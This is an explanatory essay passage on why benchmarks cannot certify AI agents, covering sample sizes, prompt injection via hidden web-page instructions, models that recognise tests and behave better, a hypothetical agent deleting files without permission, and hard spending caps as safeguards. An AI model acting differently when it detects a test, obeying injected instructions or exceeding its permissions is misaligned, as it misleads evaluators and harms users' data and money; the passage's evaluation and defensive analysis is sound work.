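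Even without errors, 26 tasks run five times each give only 130 results. If an agent had no violations in 130 independent runs, we could conclude from the zero-failure rule only that its violation rate was probably below 2.3%, and repeated runs of one task are not fully independent. Rabanser and colleagues used one set of supporting software per benchmark and had a language model judge the violations, and both choices could also affect the results. The metrics are useful for comparing agents and finding weaknesses, but the tests are far too small to certify an agent that handles millions of payments.

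The study also leaves out deliberate attacks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker gets an agent to carry out an unauthorised task, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. The AgentDojo benchmark measures how often such attacks succeed and how well the agent does its assigned task with and without them. A low rate of successful attacks is weaker evidence than a low rate of pump failures, because attackers will look for new methods.

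Standards for agents are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose first subjects include security and verifying agents' identities. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deploying an agent beyond a trial, with stricter levels for more autonomous agents, but they don't propose values. An agent that fails unpredictably at 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work but unacceptable without that review.

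### When an agent recognises the test

Unlike an aircraft pump, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, because test tasks often have invented names, tidy files or an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the model then behaves better than it would in use, the test understates the risk. The carmakers' defeat devices had the same effect on emissions tests, but people programmed those deliberately, whereas a model may learn to distinguish tests from real use during training without anyone intending it.

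Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 1% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of test tasks, testers will measure a deletion rate of about 0.1%. Running ten times as many tests would narrow the margin of error around that figure without bringing it closer to the real rate of 1%, because the zero-failure rule and other statistical methods assume that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

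Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by using copies of real tasks and files. They can also check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, although a model may do so without mentioning it there. The most direct check is to compare the violation rate in tests with the rate in monitored use. A large difference would show that something was wrong with the tests, but by then the agent would already have deleted some real files.

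### What makes a metric certifiable

A metric is much easier to use for certification if engineers know the conditions in which the system will work and how the measured quantity leads to harm, and if the system stays the same after the test.

| | Aircraft system | Robot beside people | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The limits in the flight manual | One workstation and its tools | Whatever requests, files and websites it meets |
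| Path to harm | Analysed for each failure | From force and pressure to pain | Unclear for many errors |
| Stability | Fixed design, with reviewed changes | Fixed until the job changes | Models, tools and websites can change at any time |

A contact force does well on all three, so a few measurements can show whether the robot hits a worker too hard. An aircraft's failure probability depends on longer calculations, but engineers know what each failure does and what conditions the aircraft must withstand. An agent's benchmark score does badly on all three because the tasks may not resemble its real work, a failed task may do no harm or may destroy a company's records, and the developer may replace the model the following week. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend varying the test conditions and repeating the tests over time.

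Aviation has a precedent for cases where no suitable probability exists. The circumstances of an emergency evacuation vary so much that the FAA couldn't define scenarios for calculating how likely escape equipment is to fail. It exempts this equipment from the probability limits and instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

The same approach would suit many software agents. Suppose a company's payment system refuses any refund above $50 and stops an agent after 200 refunds a day. The agent can then lose at most $10,000 a day in refunds, however it behaves. Like the robot's cap on force, this limit still holds if the developer replaces the model or if the model behaves well only in tests. An assessor can check the limit by trying to exceed it. Such limits work best for harm that can be counted. A single message can leak a whole customer list, so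 to protect confidential data the company would have to deny the agent access to it.
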